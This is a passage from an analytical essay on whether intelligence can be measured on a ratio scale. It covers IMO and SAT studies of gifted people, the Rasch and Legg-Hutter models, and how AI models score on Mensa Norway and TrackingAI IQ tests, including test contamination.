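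IMO scores predict later achievement in mathematics, at least for people. Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people whose last IMO was between 1981 and 2000. Among entrants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. They had not assumed they would find this link, because IMO problems have known solutions and contestants must solve them quickly, without books or colleagues, whereas research mathematicians also have to work out which questions to ask.

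Someone has to establish the same link separately for AI. It has held up rather well within mathematics, where AI has gone on to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials. But a perfect IMO score gives little idea of whether an AI can run a company or design a cancer trial.

The method also can't measure ability above that of the best human. Seven of the 666 contestants in 2026 got full marks too, and NDTV reports that an investor who tried the questions on four other AI models got a full 42 from each. These scores don't show which model is best, or whether the problems were hard for any of them. The post acknowledges that the true figure could be higher than 177. A harder contest would help, but only up to 195, because the method works by counting people and there are only 8 billion.

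The post's author had started from a friend's different idea of letting an AI write the exam. The friend argued that an AI must be smarter than experts if it can pose questions that they can't answer with all their usual tools, but whose answers they can easily check. Readers objected that this is too easy, because anybody can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the factors, which takes no intelligence. The friend had already ruled out such tricks by requiring the AI to solve its own exam without the answer key. An exam like this could show that an AI is smarter than the experts, and AIs could be ranked by which ones can solve the others' questions, but it wouldn't show how much smarter than the experts any of them is.

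### Doubling the odds

Item response theory can give "twice as able" a definite meaning. In Rasch's formula, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are exp(ability − difficulty). Adding the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to someone's ability doubles their odds on every question. So we could call one test-taker twice as able as another if the first has twice the second's odds on every question.

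Doubling the odds of a correct answer is a much smaller improvement than it sounds. If the weaker test-taker has a 50% chance on a question, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, a 67% chance. A 90% chance becomes 95%. The chance nearly doubles only on very hard questions, for example from 1% to just under 2%.

How many IQ points a doubling of ability adds depends on how widely abilities vary. Doubling adds 0.69 units on Rasch's scale, which is about 10 IQ points if the standard deviation among adults is one unit, and about 5 if it is two. An AI "twice as able" as a person with an IQ of 195 would therefore have an IQ between 200 and 205. Urban's AI, which is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human, would have an IQ of 281 if the standard deviation is one unit, whereas multiplying IQs gives 17 million. Few people who talk about an AI twice as smart as the smartest human can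 mean a difference of only 10 IQ points.

The meaning of "twice the ability" also depends on which formula we choose. We could rewrite Rasch's model so that doubling ability quadruples the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50% chance to 80%. Both versions fit every test-taker's answers equally well.

Placing a very capable AI on the human scale is also difficult in practice. On a question ten units above the best person's ability, that person's chance of answering correctly is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and no tester will ever see that happen. The tester would need a chain of weaker AIs and easier questions between the person and the AI, with neighbors in the chain close enough in ability that both sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Every link adds some error. Nine links have three times the error of one if the errors are independent, and nine times if they all lean the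 same way.

### Looking for a true zero

Haier wanted a ratio scale for a different reason. Several research teams had announced that memory exercises raise intelligence, and he argued that a few extra points on a test couldn't establish this. The most compelling proof would need a scale on which zero means no intelligence, and no such scale existed then or exists now. He suggested, among other things, measuring the density of brain tissue and comparing it with a norm group, but that would still only rank a person against other people.

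He had more hope for the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to replace IQ with speed on simple standardised tasks. In a typical task, a person watches one or several lights and, when one comes on, presses the button beside it as fast as possible. Time has a true zero, so 200 milliseconds is half of 400, and people who are faster at such tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

Suppose the average adult takes 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on, with a standard deviation of 47, and that we convert these times directly into IQs at 15 points per standard deviation. Someone with an IQ of 130 takes 156 milliseconds and someone with an IQ of 70 takes 344, so the quicker person is 2.2 times as fast. The reaction time reaches zero at an IQ of about 180, and a person with an IQ of 300 would have to press the button about 377 milliseconds before the light came on.

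We can avoid this absurdity by using the ratio of reaction times instead of IQ, but then an electronic circuit that responds in a millionth of a second would be 250,000 times as intelligent as the average adult. Jensen's scale is an excellent measure of reaction time. It can stand in for intelligence only because the two correlate in people, and there is no reason to expect them to correlate in a circuit. Memory span has the same drawback. Someone who can repeat fourteen digits has twice the span of someone who can repeat seven, but any phone can repeat a million.

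The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic doubt about whether ability is a quantity at all. Amounts of a quantity add up, as two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Michell complained that Stevens's broad definition of measurement let psychologists assign numbers to abilities without testing whether abilities add up in this way. Levels of an ability might have an order without being amounts that can be added. A student who understands calculus is better at mathematics than one who knows only arithmetic, but learning more arithmetic would not give the second student an understanding of calculus.

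Michell also pointed out that, oddly, the distances on Rasch's scale come from how erratic people are. If people were perfectly consistent, so that everyone solved every question below their level and failed every question above it, testers could put people and questions in order but couldn't tell how far apart any two of them were.

IQ tests are still useful, and Michell didn't prove that ability isn't a quantity. People used thermometers to rank temperatures long before physicists understood heat well enough to find absolute zero. Somebody may eventually find a zero point for intelligence, but that would probably take a theory of what intelligence is, which harder tests won't supply.

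### How far up human scores still carry information

Some people argue that a machine with an IQ of 200 shouldn't worry anyone, because people with IQs that high don't change the world. Lists of the highest IQs ever reported consist mainly of people who are famous for nothing else. Christopher Langan, with a reported IQ of around 200, spent years in manual jobs.

The scores on these lists are hard to believe. If IQs follow the bell curve, only one person in 76 billion exceeds 200, so the expected number of such people alive today is about 0.1. Many of the scores are ratio IQs from childhood or come from tests with no proper norm group. The lists are also a biased sample, because a person with a very high IQ who wins a Nobel Prize becomes famous for the prize rather than the IQ.

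Even if the scores are accurate, we should expect most people with record IQ scores to have fairly ordinary careers. Given the correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance, we would expect someone 6.33 standard deviations above average in IQ to be about 0.31 × 6.33 ≈ 2 standard deviations above average at their job. That would put the smartest person in the world in the top 2 or 3% of workers, which is very good but not extraordinary. The correlation may not hold that far up, but the calculation shows why a few people with record scores and unremarkable careers are poor evidence that ability stops mattering.

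Much better evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. Clever children all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes the careers of more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% for ability. The researchers divided them into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared them more than 25 years later. Those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, publish research, secure patents and reach the top 5% of incomes. Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier researchers thought ability stopped mattering above some threshold because their tests were too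 easy, their samples were too small, their follow-ups were too short, or they measured success by achievements too common among clever people.

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people who scored at least 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section or 630 on its verbal section before turning 13. About 1 child in 10,000 scores this high, which corresponds to an IQ of 156. By their thirties, 44% had a doctorate, compared with 23% of people in the top 1% of ability and about 2% of the general population. By age 38, 15% held patents, compared with about 1% of Americans.

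Not every comparison shows such a large gain. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades after their tests, 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. The figure was 7.5% in the 1-in-10,000 group, but only 4.3% in a similar group of 259 people from a Duke University talent search. Both smaller groups were younger when researchers counted, so some members may have got tenure later.

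These studies can't show how much of the success is due to ability. A high SAT score at 13 impresses parents, teachers and universities, and their help may explain part of the success. Lubinski and Benbow report that the pattern remains among people with similar degrees from universities of similar quality, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Circumstances do matter, since Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants with the same score from rich countries.

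Evidence from the IMO extends a little higher up the scale, at least for mathematics and science. Agarwal and colleagues found that 1 in 56 IMO gold medallists later won a major science prize, compared with 1 in 862 Caltech graduates, the highest rate among the leading universities they studied. By the blog post's estimate, an American gold medallist has a math IQ of 171, so differences in score are still somewhat informative at about that level. Above it, there are too few people to study, and scores approach the tests' maximum. The 21 people in Kell and colleagues' sample who took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 on the math SAT before they were 13, so the test could hardly tell the best of them apart.

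A single score also doesn't show that two people with the same very high IQ can be good at quite different things. Some of the children with 1-in-10,000 mathematics scores were only around the top 1% in verbal reasoning, and the children with the reverse pattern tended to end up in different careers. In another group of 563, mathematics and verbal scores at age 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which of four kinds of creative work, from patents to publications in the humanities, people were doing by 48. Adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%.

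## Whether all minds can be ranked on one scale

An IQ summarises a person fairly well because people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others. Other animals don't necessarily follow that pattern, and researchers have to measure whether AI systems do. If a mind can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, anyone who calls it smarter than another mind has to decide how much each task counts.

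### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no correct way to rank all minds on one scale. They reject what they call the linear model, which puts all intelligent beings in a rough order from less to more intelligent. People use this model when they expect AI to pass from "narrow" systems through human level to superintelligence, or when they expect intelligence to grow exponentially, since a graph of that growth needs an axis for intelligence.

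Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to sort tasks into types, weight each type, score the system on each, and combine the scores. Other people could reasonably choose differently at every step. They write that if "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

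Human vision is one example of an ability that is hard to place on a single scale. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, and AI researchers have worked on it for decades, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would omit a large part of what brains do, while including it would require deciding how much seeing counts relative to reasoning.

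Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to setting the weights by the tasks people care about, because this favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily but are slow at arithmetic and can hold only a few things in mind at once. They argue that calling a machine unintelligent because it fails outside its own environment is as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being clumsy in the sea. This is a good objection to calling such a scale objective, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether AI will take people's jobs or outmanoeuvre them, because only certain tasks are relevant to that question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

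Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways not seen in people, sometimes within a single subject. Image classifiers, for example, can recognise objects under a wide range of conditions, yet fail when someone alters a picture in ways people wouldn't notice. They cite experiments suggesting that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics have taken these failures as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score shows how intelligent an AI is overall.

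Particular mistakes also tend not to last. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could program in Python and speak dozens of languages. A reader replied that such failures were getting harder to find, and that OpenAI's o3 had just succeeded at the same task. The poster answered that the general point still held, because the boundary between what the models could and couldn't do was far sharper than the poster had expected.

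Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found *Wired* magazine, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that if intelligence were a single dimension, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but that nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly concluded that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

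### How the weights decide the order

Suppose system A scores 95 on one task and 30 on another, while system B scores 60 on both. If the tasks count equally, A leads 62.5 to 60. If the first task counts for 40% and the second for 60%, A's score falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30 = 56, and B leads with 60. B leads whenever the first task's weight is below about 46%.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how we divide the tasks. If we split the second task into two parts and A scores 30 on each, A's average falls to (95 + 30 + 30)/3 = 51.7, which puts it below B even though neither system has changed.

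Averaging the scores is also a choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that one might want a serious weakness to lower the total a lot, however good the system is elsewhere. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root does this. A then gets √(95 × 30) = 53.4 and B gets 60, so B ranks above A even with equal weights.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that prediction can be scored in a way everyone has to accept. In the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they point out that there is only one reality to check predictions against, so minds that get better at predicting will tend to agree with one another. They contrast this with steering, their word for bringing about the outcomes one wants, because different minds may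 want different outcomes. Checking predictions against reality is a fair way to score each forecast, but ranking a forecaster who is better on the weather against one who is better on elections again requires weights.

### Universal intelligence

The most serious attempt at a single scale avoids picking tasks by including every task that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google, where Marcus Hutter also works. Their formula is

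Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Each μ is an environment that sends the agent observations and rewards. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many land heads. Always guessing one head wins half the time if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

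V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only use environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all these environments.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Test-takers already need this principle to score well on IQ tests. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k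 + 48 produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58.

The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores low because chess is only one environment, and it is fairly complex, so it has a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats them, would score higher than Deep Blue because it can make some progress in almost any environment. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

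However, nobody can calculate the score. Finding the shortest program that describes something would require knowing what all the shorter programs do, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggested approximating the score by testing agents in randomly generated environments, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. Legg and Hutter also couldn't say where a human would rank. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

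The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs, because a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. The added length matters little when comparing very long programs, but a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

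Suppose the two tasks are the only environments, and treat the scores of Systems A and B as rewards, so that A gets 0.95 on the first and 0.30 on the second, while B gets 0.60 on both. On one machine, the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A then scores 0.128 and B scores 0.094. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, and A scores 0.067 while B still scores 0.094, which puts B ahead.

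Hutter himself helped show how much the choice of reference machine can distort the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to either maximum reward forever or no reward forever. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. By choosing which move is right, they can put AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, at the bottom of the scale. With a similar trick, they can bring an agent that does nothing as close to the top as they like. They call the score "entirely subjective".

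These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say, and it would be reasonable to rule them out if somebody could define a natural machine. The best-known attempt to do so failed. Requiring a short translator from some standard machine doesn't help either, because somebody has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Hutter may be right to expect that the choice among simple machines will make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.

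Even if everyone agreed on the machine, the weights would be odd. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection seems right, since a task can be simple to describe and not matter to anyone.

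The measure wouldn't give a meaning to "twice as smart" anyway, because its zero point is a convention, as it is in Celsius. Leike and Hutter note that it is natural to choose a reference machine on which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent can reach 1, so nothing could be twice as intelligent as the random agent. If rewards ran from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the random agent would score 0, and doubling its score would still give 0.

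Legg and Hutter still use the measure loosely in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might follow human-level AI. The report treats intelligence as a continuum on this scale but says its use of the score is "not literal". It also acknowledges that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. It suggests that if all computable tasks are too many, one could keep only those of current and future human interest. That is sensible, but it means choosing tasks by hand again.

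### Better at every task

A machine can be smarter than a person even if no single scale ranks all minds. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball as an example. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. There may be no correct way to weigh these skills, but every major league center fielder is a far better player than the post's author, because they are all better than him at every one of them.

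If one system scores higher than another on every task, its weighted average is also higher, whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. A system C that scores 97 and 65 beats both A and B under every weighting, even though A and B have no fixed order. Minds can therefore have a partial order, in which only some pairs have a definite ranking. Kelly's animal examples show only that many pairs of minds have no definite ranking.

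A partial order doesn't measure how much smarter one mind is than another. Suppose an AI scores 90 on one task and 99 on another, while the best person scores 30 and 90. The AI is ahead however the tasks are weighted. But it is three times as good if only the first task counts, 1.1 times as good if only the second does, and twice as good if the first task has a weight of about 73%. These ratios assume that a score of 90 means a performance three times as good as a score of 30. If the scores only rank performances, the AI is still ahead on both tasks, but the ratios are meaningless.

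Physical size works the same way. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody, argues that no machine can ever be larger than a human, partly because "human-level largeness" is meaningless. According to the parody, the term might refer to height, volume, weight or something more complicated, so any future machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. A lamp post, for instance, is taller than a person only in a narrow sense. The joke works because a blue whale is obviously larger than a person on all of these measures. But there is no single answer to how many times larger it is, since the whale is around 15 times as long and perhaps 2,000 times as heavy.

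The parody is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but intelligence is harder to measure than height or weight. A reader of the Princeton post made this objection to the baseball comparison, noting that we have a good idea of a center fielder's component skills and can measure them, and asking whether the same is true of intelligence. Without an agreed list of component skills, nobody can check that a machine is better at all of them.

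The list also can't include every task. Leike and Hutter prove that if we allow every computable task, no agent is better than another at all of them. For any two agents, we can find the first situation in which they would act differently, then build a task that recreates it and forever rewards the worse agent's choice. Such tasks are perverse, and it is reasonable to exclude them, but "better at every task" then means every task on some shorter list, such as the tasks that people do for a living.

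Kelly's second claim is easier to test. He predicted that no single AI will do everything better than we do, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once and a general-purpose machine can't beat specialised ones. This prediction rather undercuts his first claim, because it relies on a possible meaning for "smarter than humans". The trade-off he relied on has also turned out to be much weaker than he thought. Genewein and colleagues list tasks that frontier models can already do at high cost, including translating 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

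### Worse at a few tasks

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They also accept that greater intelligence may not always bring a matching gain in power. But they argue that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and us. This argument doesn't require a machine that is better at everything. It also makes a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the points are.

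Humans don't beat chimpanzees at every mental task. A commenter on the forum post about intelligence graphs bets that a chimpanzee would be better than even an athletic man at planning a route through the trees and judging which branches to avoid. If only planning climbing routes counted, chimpanzees would rank as smarter than humans, but hardly anyone would accept that weighting.

It can take an extreme weighting to rank a person above an AI that is better at most tasks. Suppose an AI scores 90 on 97 tasks out of 100, where a person scores 50, but only 20 on the other three, where the person scores 80. With equal weights, the AI averages 87.9 and the person 50.9. The AI leads by 40 points on each of the 97 tasks and trails by 60 on each of the other three, so the person has the higher average only if those three tasks together get more than 40/(40 + 60) = 40% of the weight. The AI therefore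 ranks as smarter than this person under any roughly even weighting, though not under every possible one.

An AI could be smarter than any human in this sense and still be worse at every task than the best human at that task. For example, if ten champions each score 95 on a different task and 60 on the other nine, an AI that scores 90 on all ten would lose to a champion at every task. But with equal weights, the AI averages 90 and each champion averages 63.5. A champion would come out ahead overall only if their best task had more than 86% of the weight. An AI would be ahead of every person under every weighting only if it beat the best human at each task.

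An average can hide a weakness in a skill that a project can't do without. An AI that designs excellent experiments but can't run them will discover nothing by itself. Another commenter on the forum post hoped that uneven abilities might make AI safer, because a dangerous system could make serious errors of judgment. That depends on whether the system can work around its weaknesses. It could pay people to run its experiments, or use another program for the part it is bad at. For example, a language model that is poor at working out what a piece of code does can run the code. Long-term planning would be harder to delegate, because the system would have to recognise that its own plan was bad.

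Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems have different designs. They may well be right, but whether we should find this comforting depends on what the advantages are. Chimpanzees are still better than people at climbing trees, but people decide whether to cut down the forests where chimpanzees live.

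## What happens when AI systems take IQ tests

Long before ChatGPT, a short program reached ordinary human scores on IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of Perl that searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify its type, then applied a rule written for that type. For a number sequence, the program checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount or multiple, or followed one of the few other patterns common in IQ tests.

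The program averaged 96 on 12 tests, with a good deal of help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. It couldn't read picture questions, so they gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on average. A small change in wording could make it fail, and its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, a spread of 3.6 standard deviations that would be very unusual for a person. A small version of the machine Bostrom imagined, which solves test questions and does little else, therefore already existed.

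In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to get a computer through a set of IQ tests that he and his colleagues would write specially for it. He doubted that anyone would try soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program had already taken up the challenge. But that program hadn't met Detterman's most useful condition, that the tests be new so that nobody could give the program the answers in advance.

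### How TrackingAI works

Today's language models can take an IQ test without special programming. In March 2024, the writer Maxim Lott gave several of them the online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs, and published the results as *AIs ranked by IQ*. He now tests new models on the website TrackingAI, and most news stories about an AI's IQ are based on its results.

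Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. Each correct answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong answers. The result is an IQ between 85 and 145.

Lott found GPT-4 "unscoreable" until he described the puzzles in words. It then averaged 13 correct answers out of 35, according to Best of AI's (2024) summary of his article, and Lott estimated its IQ at 85. Claude 3 was the first model to pass 100. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, got 25 right. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* describes this as better than nine out of ten people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119.

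The 12 extra correct answers raised the score by about 34 points, so each puzzle is worth nearly 3 IQ points. At that rate, a program guessing at random would get about six right and score around 65. Lott made a similar check by simulating a million random guessers and working out how many each model beat.

TrackingAI reports the average of a model's seven latest attempts, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. If a model refuses to answer, the site repeats the prompt up to ten times, though CryptoSlate's account of the prompts seems to describe TrackingAI's political questionnaire rather than its puzzles. The site published no margin of error with these averages, and they can vary so much that a five-point lead over another model means very little. CryptoSlate gives o1 Pro a score of 122 in April 2025, while a table on the blog Mr Branding (2025) gives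 it 102 in June. The same table gives Claude 4 Sonnet 118, while Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), published about a week earlier, gives it 127.

TrackingAI also has an offline test, made up of new puzzles that Lott wrote and kept off the internet so that AI companies couldn't have included them in their training data. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) lists the newest scores, from mid-July 2026: several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 136, Claude 5 Fable at 130, and the next models between about 117 and 123. No model had scored above 130 on this test before GPT-5.6.

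OpenAI's o3 had scored 116 on the offline test in April 2025, so the top score rose by at least 20 points in 15 months, or about 16 points a year. That is close to Altman's guess of one standard deviation a year. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found a much faster rise because it started earlier. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the best score in its data rose from about 70 to 125 on the offline test and from about 80 to 140 on the public one. The starting point for the public test looks too low, since Lott had already reported a score above 100 for Claude 3 in March 2024.

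Jaš extended both trends in straight lines. His line for the offline test reached 140 in June 2026, which was a little too high but a reasonable forecast. His line for the public test reached 170 in September 2026, although the test's maximum score is 145.

### Whether GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 or 150

News reports in spring 2026 gave two scores for GPT-5.4 Pro on the public test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150, while VentureBeat reported 145. Both scores come from TrackingAI, but for different versions of the model. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists the 145 under "GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision)", the version that looks at the pictures. The 150 is for the version that reads the puzzles in words.

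Mensa Norway's official scale stops at 145, so TrackingAI must have extended it to report an average of 150 over seven attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored above the limit in December 2025, with 147. CryptoSlate complained in 2025 that TrackingAI didn't explain how it converts answers into IQs. At about 3 points per puzzle, the difference between 145 and 150 is less than two puzzles.

Thirty-five puzzles on a free website are weak evidence even for an IQ of 145. Mensa Norway says its test is no substitute for a professional one, and Mensa International offers the same test, as the *Mensa IQ Challenge*, "for entertainment purposes only". If an AI model gets every puzzle right, then for any estimate of its ability, a higher one fits the answers at least as well, as with a perfect score in Rasch's model.

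### Public and offline scores

Most models do worse on the offline test. These are CryptoSlate's figures for April 2025:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |

The obvious explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online and discuss the answers, and a model trained on those discussions can reproduce a solution instead of working it out. Jaš points out that older models still score fairly well on the public test while recent models dominate the offline one, as we would expect if the older models had been trained on the public puzzles.

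The offline test may also be harder. IQ scores correct for difficulty only if the same norm group, or two very similar ones, took both tests. But extra difficulty alone should have lowered all four models' scores by roughly the same number of points, and GPT-4o lost more than three times as many as Llama 4 Maverick.

GPT-4o is the most suspicious case. It scored 95 on the public test, which corresponds to about 16 or 17 correct answers, ten more than guessing would give. Its 64 on the offline test is about what a random guesser would get, if Lott scores the two tests in a similar way. A person who can solve half the puzzles on one matrix test doesn't do as badly as a random guesser on another.

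Contamination can't fully explain the scores. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on puzzles that TrackingAI had never published, so it must be able to solve many puzzles of this kind. It may still have had an advantage over people, because a model trained on thousands of other matrix puzzles has already learned the usual rules, such as a shape rotating from one box to the next. Lott also can't test a commercial model without sending it the questions, so the AI companies have had them on their computers for some time.

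### Words and pictures

According to Mr Branding's table, in June 2025 o3 scored 133 on the public test when the puzzles were described in words, but only 86 when they were shown as pictures. Claude 4 Opus scored 118 with words and 80 with pictures. GPT-4o scored 91 with words and 63 with pictures, and 63 is about the level of guessing. The puzzles and the correct answers were the same in both versions.

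Part of the difference comes from errors in reading the image. A model that misjudges which way a triangle points will get the puzzle wrong however well it reasons. But describing a puzzle in words also solves part of it. Someone who writes that the second box contains an unshaded square with a diagonal line has already decided that shape, shading and lines matter, which people taking the test have to work out for themselves. Sanghi and Dowe raised this concern in 2003, writing that turning a picture into symbols for their program might be "overly assisting" it.

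In 2025, the worded puzzles were therefore easier, at least for a model, than the ones Mensa Norway set for people. This is no longer much of an objection, because the gap between scores in words and with pictures has closed for OpenAI's best models. In December 2025, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 in words and 135 with pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 and 145, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 in both formats on the offline test.

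o3's scores on two versions of one test differed by 47 points, a gap that would make a psychologist discard a person's result. Both scores probably described accurately what o3 could do on each version, but they weren't estimates of the same underlying number.

### AI IQ

A website called AI IQ, which became popular in May 2026, gives models IQs without giving them an IQ test. Its founder, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, starts from 12 existing AI benchmarks. VentureBeat explains that he sorts them into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, converts each result into an IQ, and averages the four groups:

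IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematics + programming + academic)

In mid-May the site listed GPT-5.5 at an IQ of about 136 and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 132. GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, was at about 75.

Shea converts benchmark results to IQ scores with difficulty curves that he set by hand. Nobody gave the 12 benchmarks to a norm group of a few thousand ordinary adults to find out what result puts a person at the 99th percentile. The score of 136 is therefore Shea's judgment of what a set of results is worth, and doesn't mean that the model did better than a particular share of people.

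Suppose Shea's curves give a model 140 for abstract reasoning, 130 for mathematics, 135 for programming and 139 for academic knowledge. Its IQ is the average, 136. If Shea's curve for abstract reasoning converted the same answers to 120 instead of 140, the model's IQ would fall to 131.

Averaging four IQs doesn't give an IQ either, even if all four are sound. Few people are outstanding at four different things, so a person who averages 136 across four tests is rarer than a person who scores 136 on one. If the tests correlate at 0.56, as in the earlier example of vocabulary and patterns, a person who averages 136 has an overall IQ of 144. To get an overall IQ, test publishers compare a person's total score with other people's totals, which Shea can't do.

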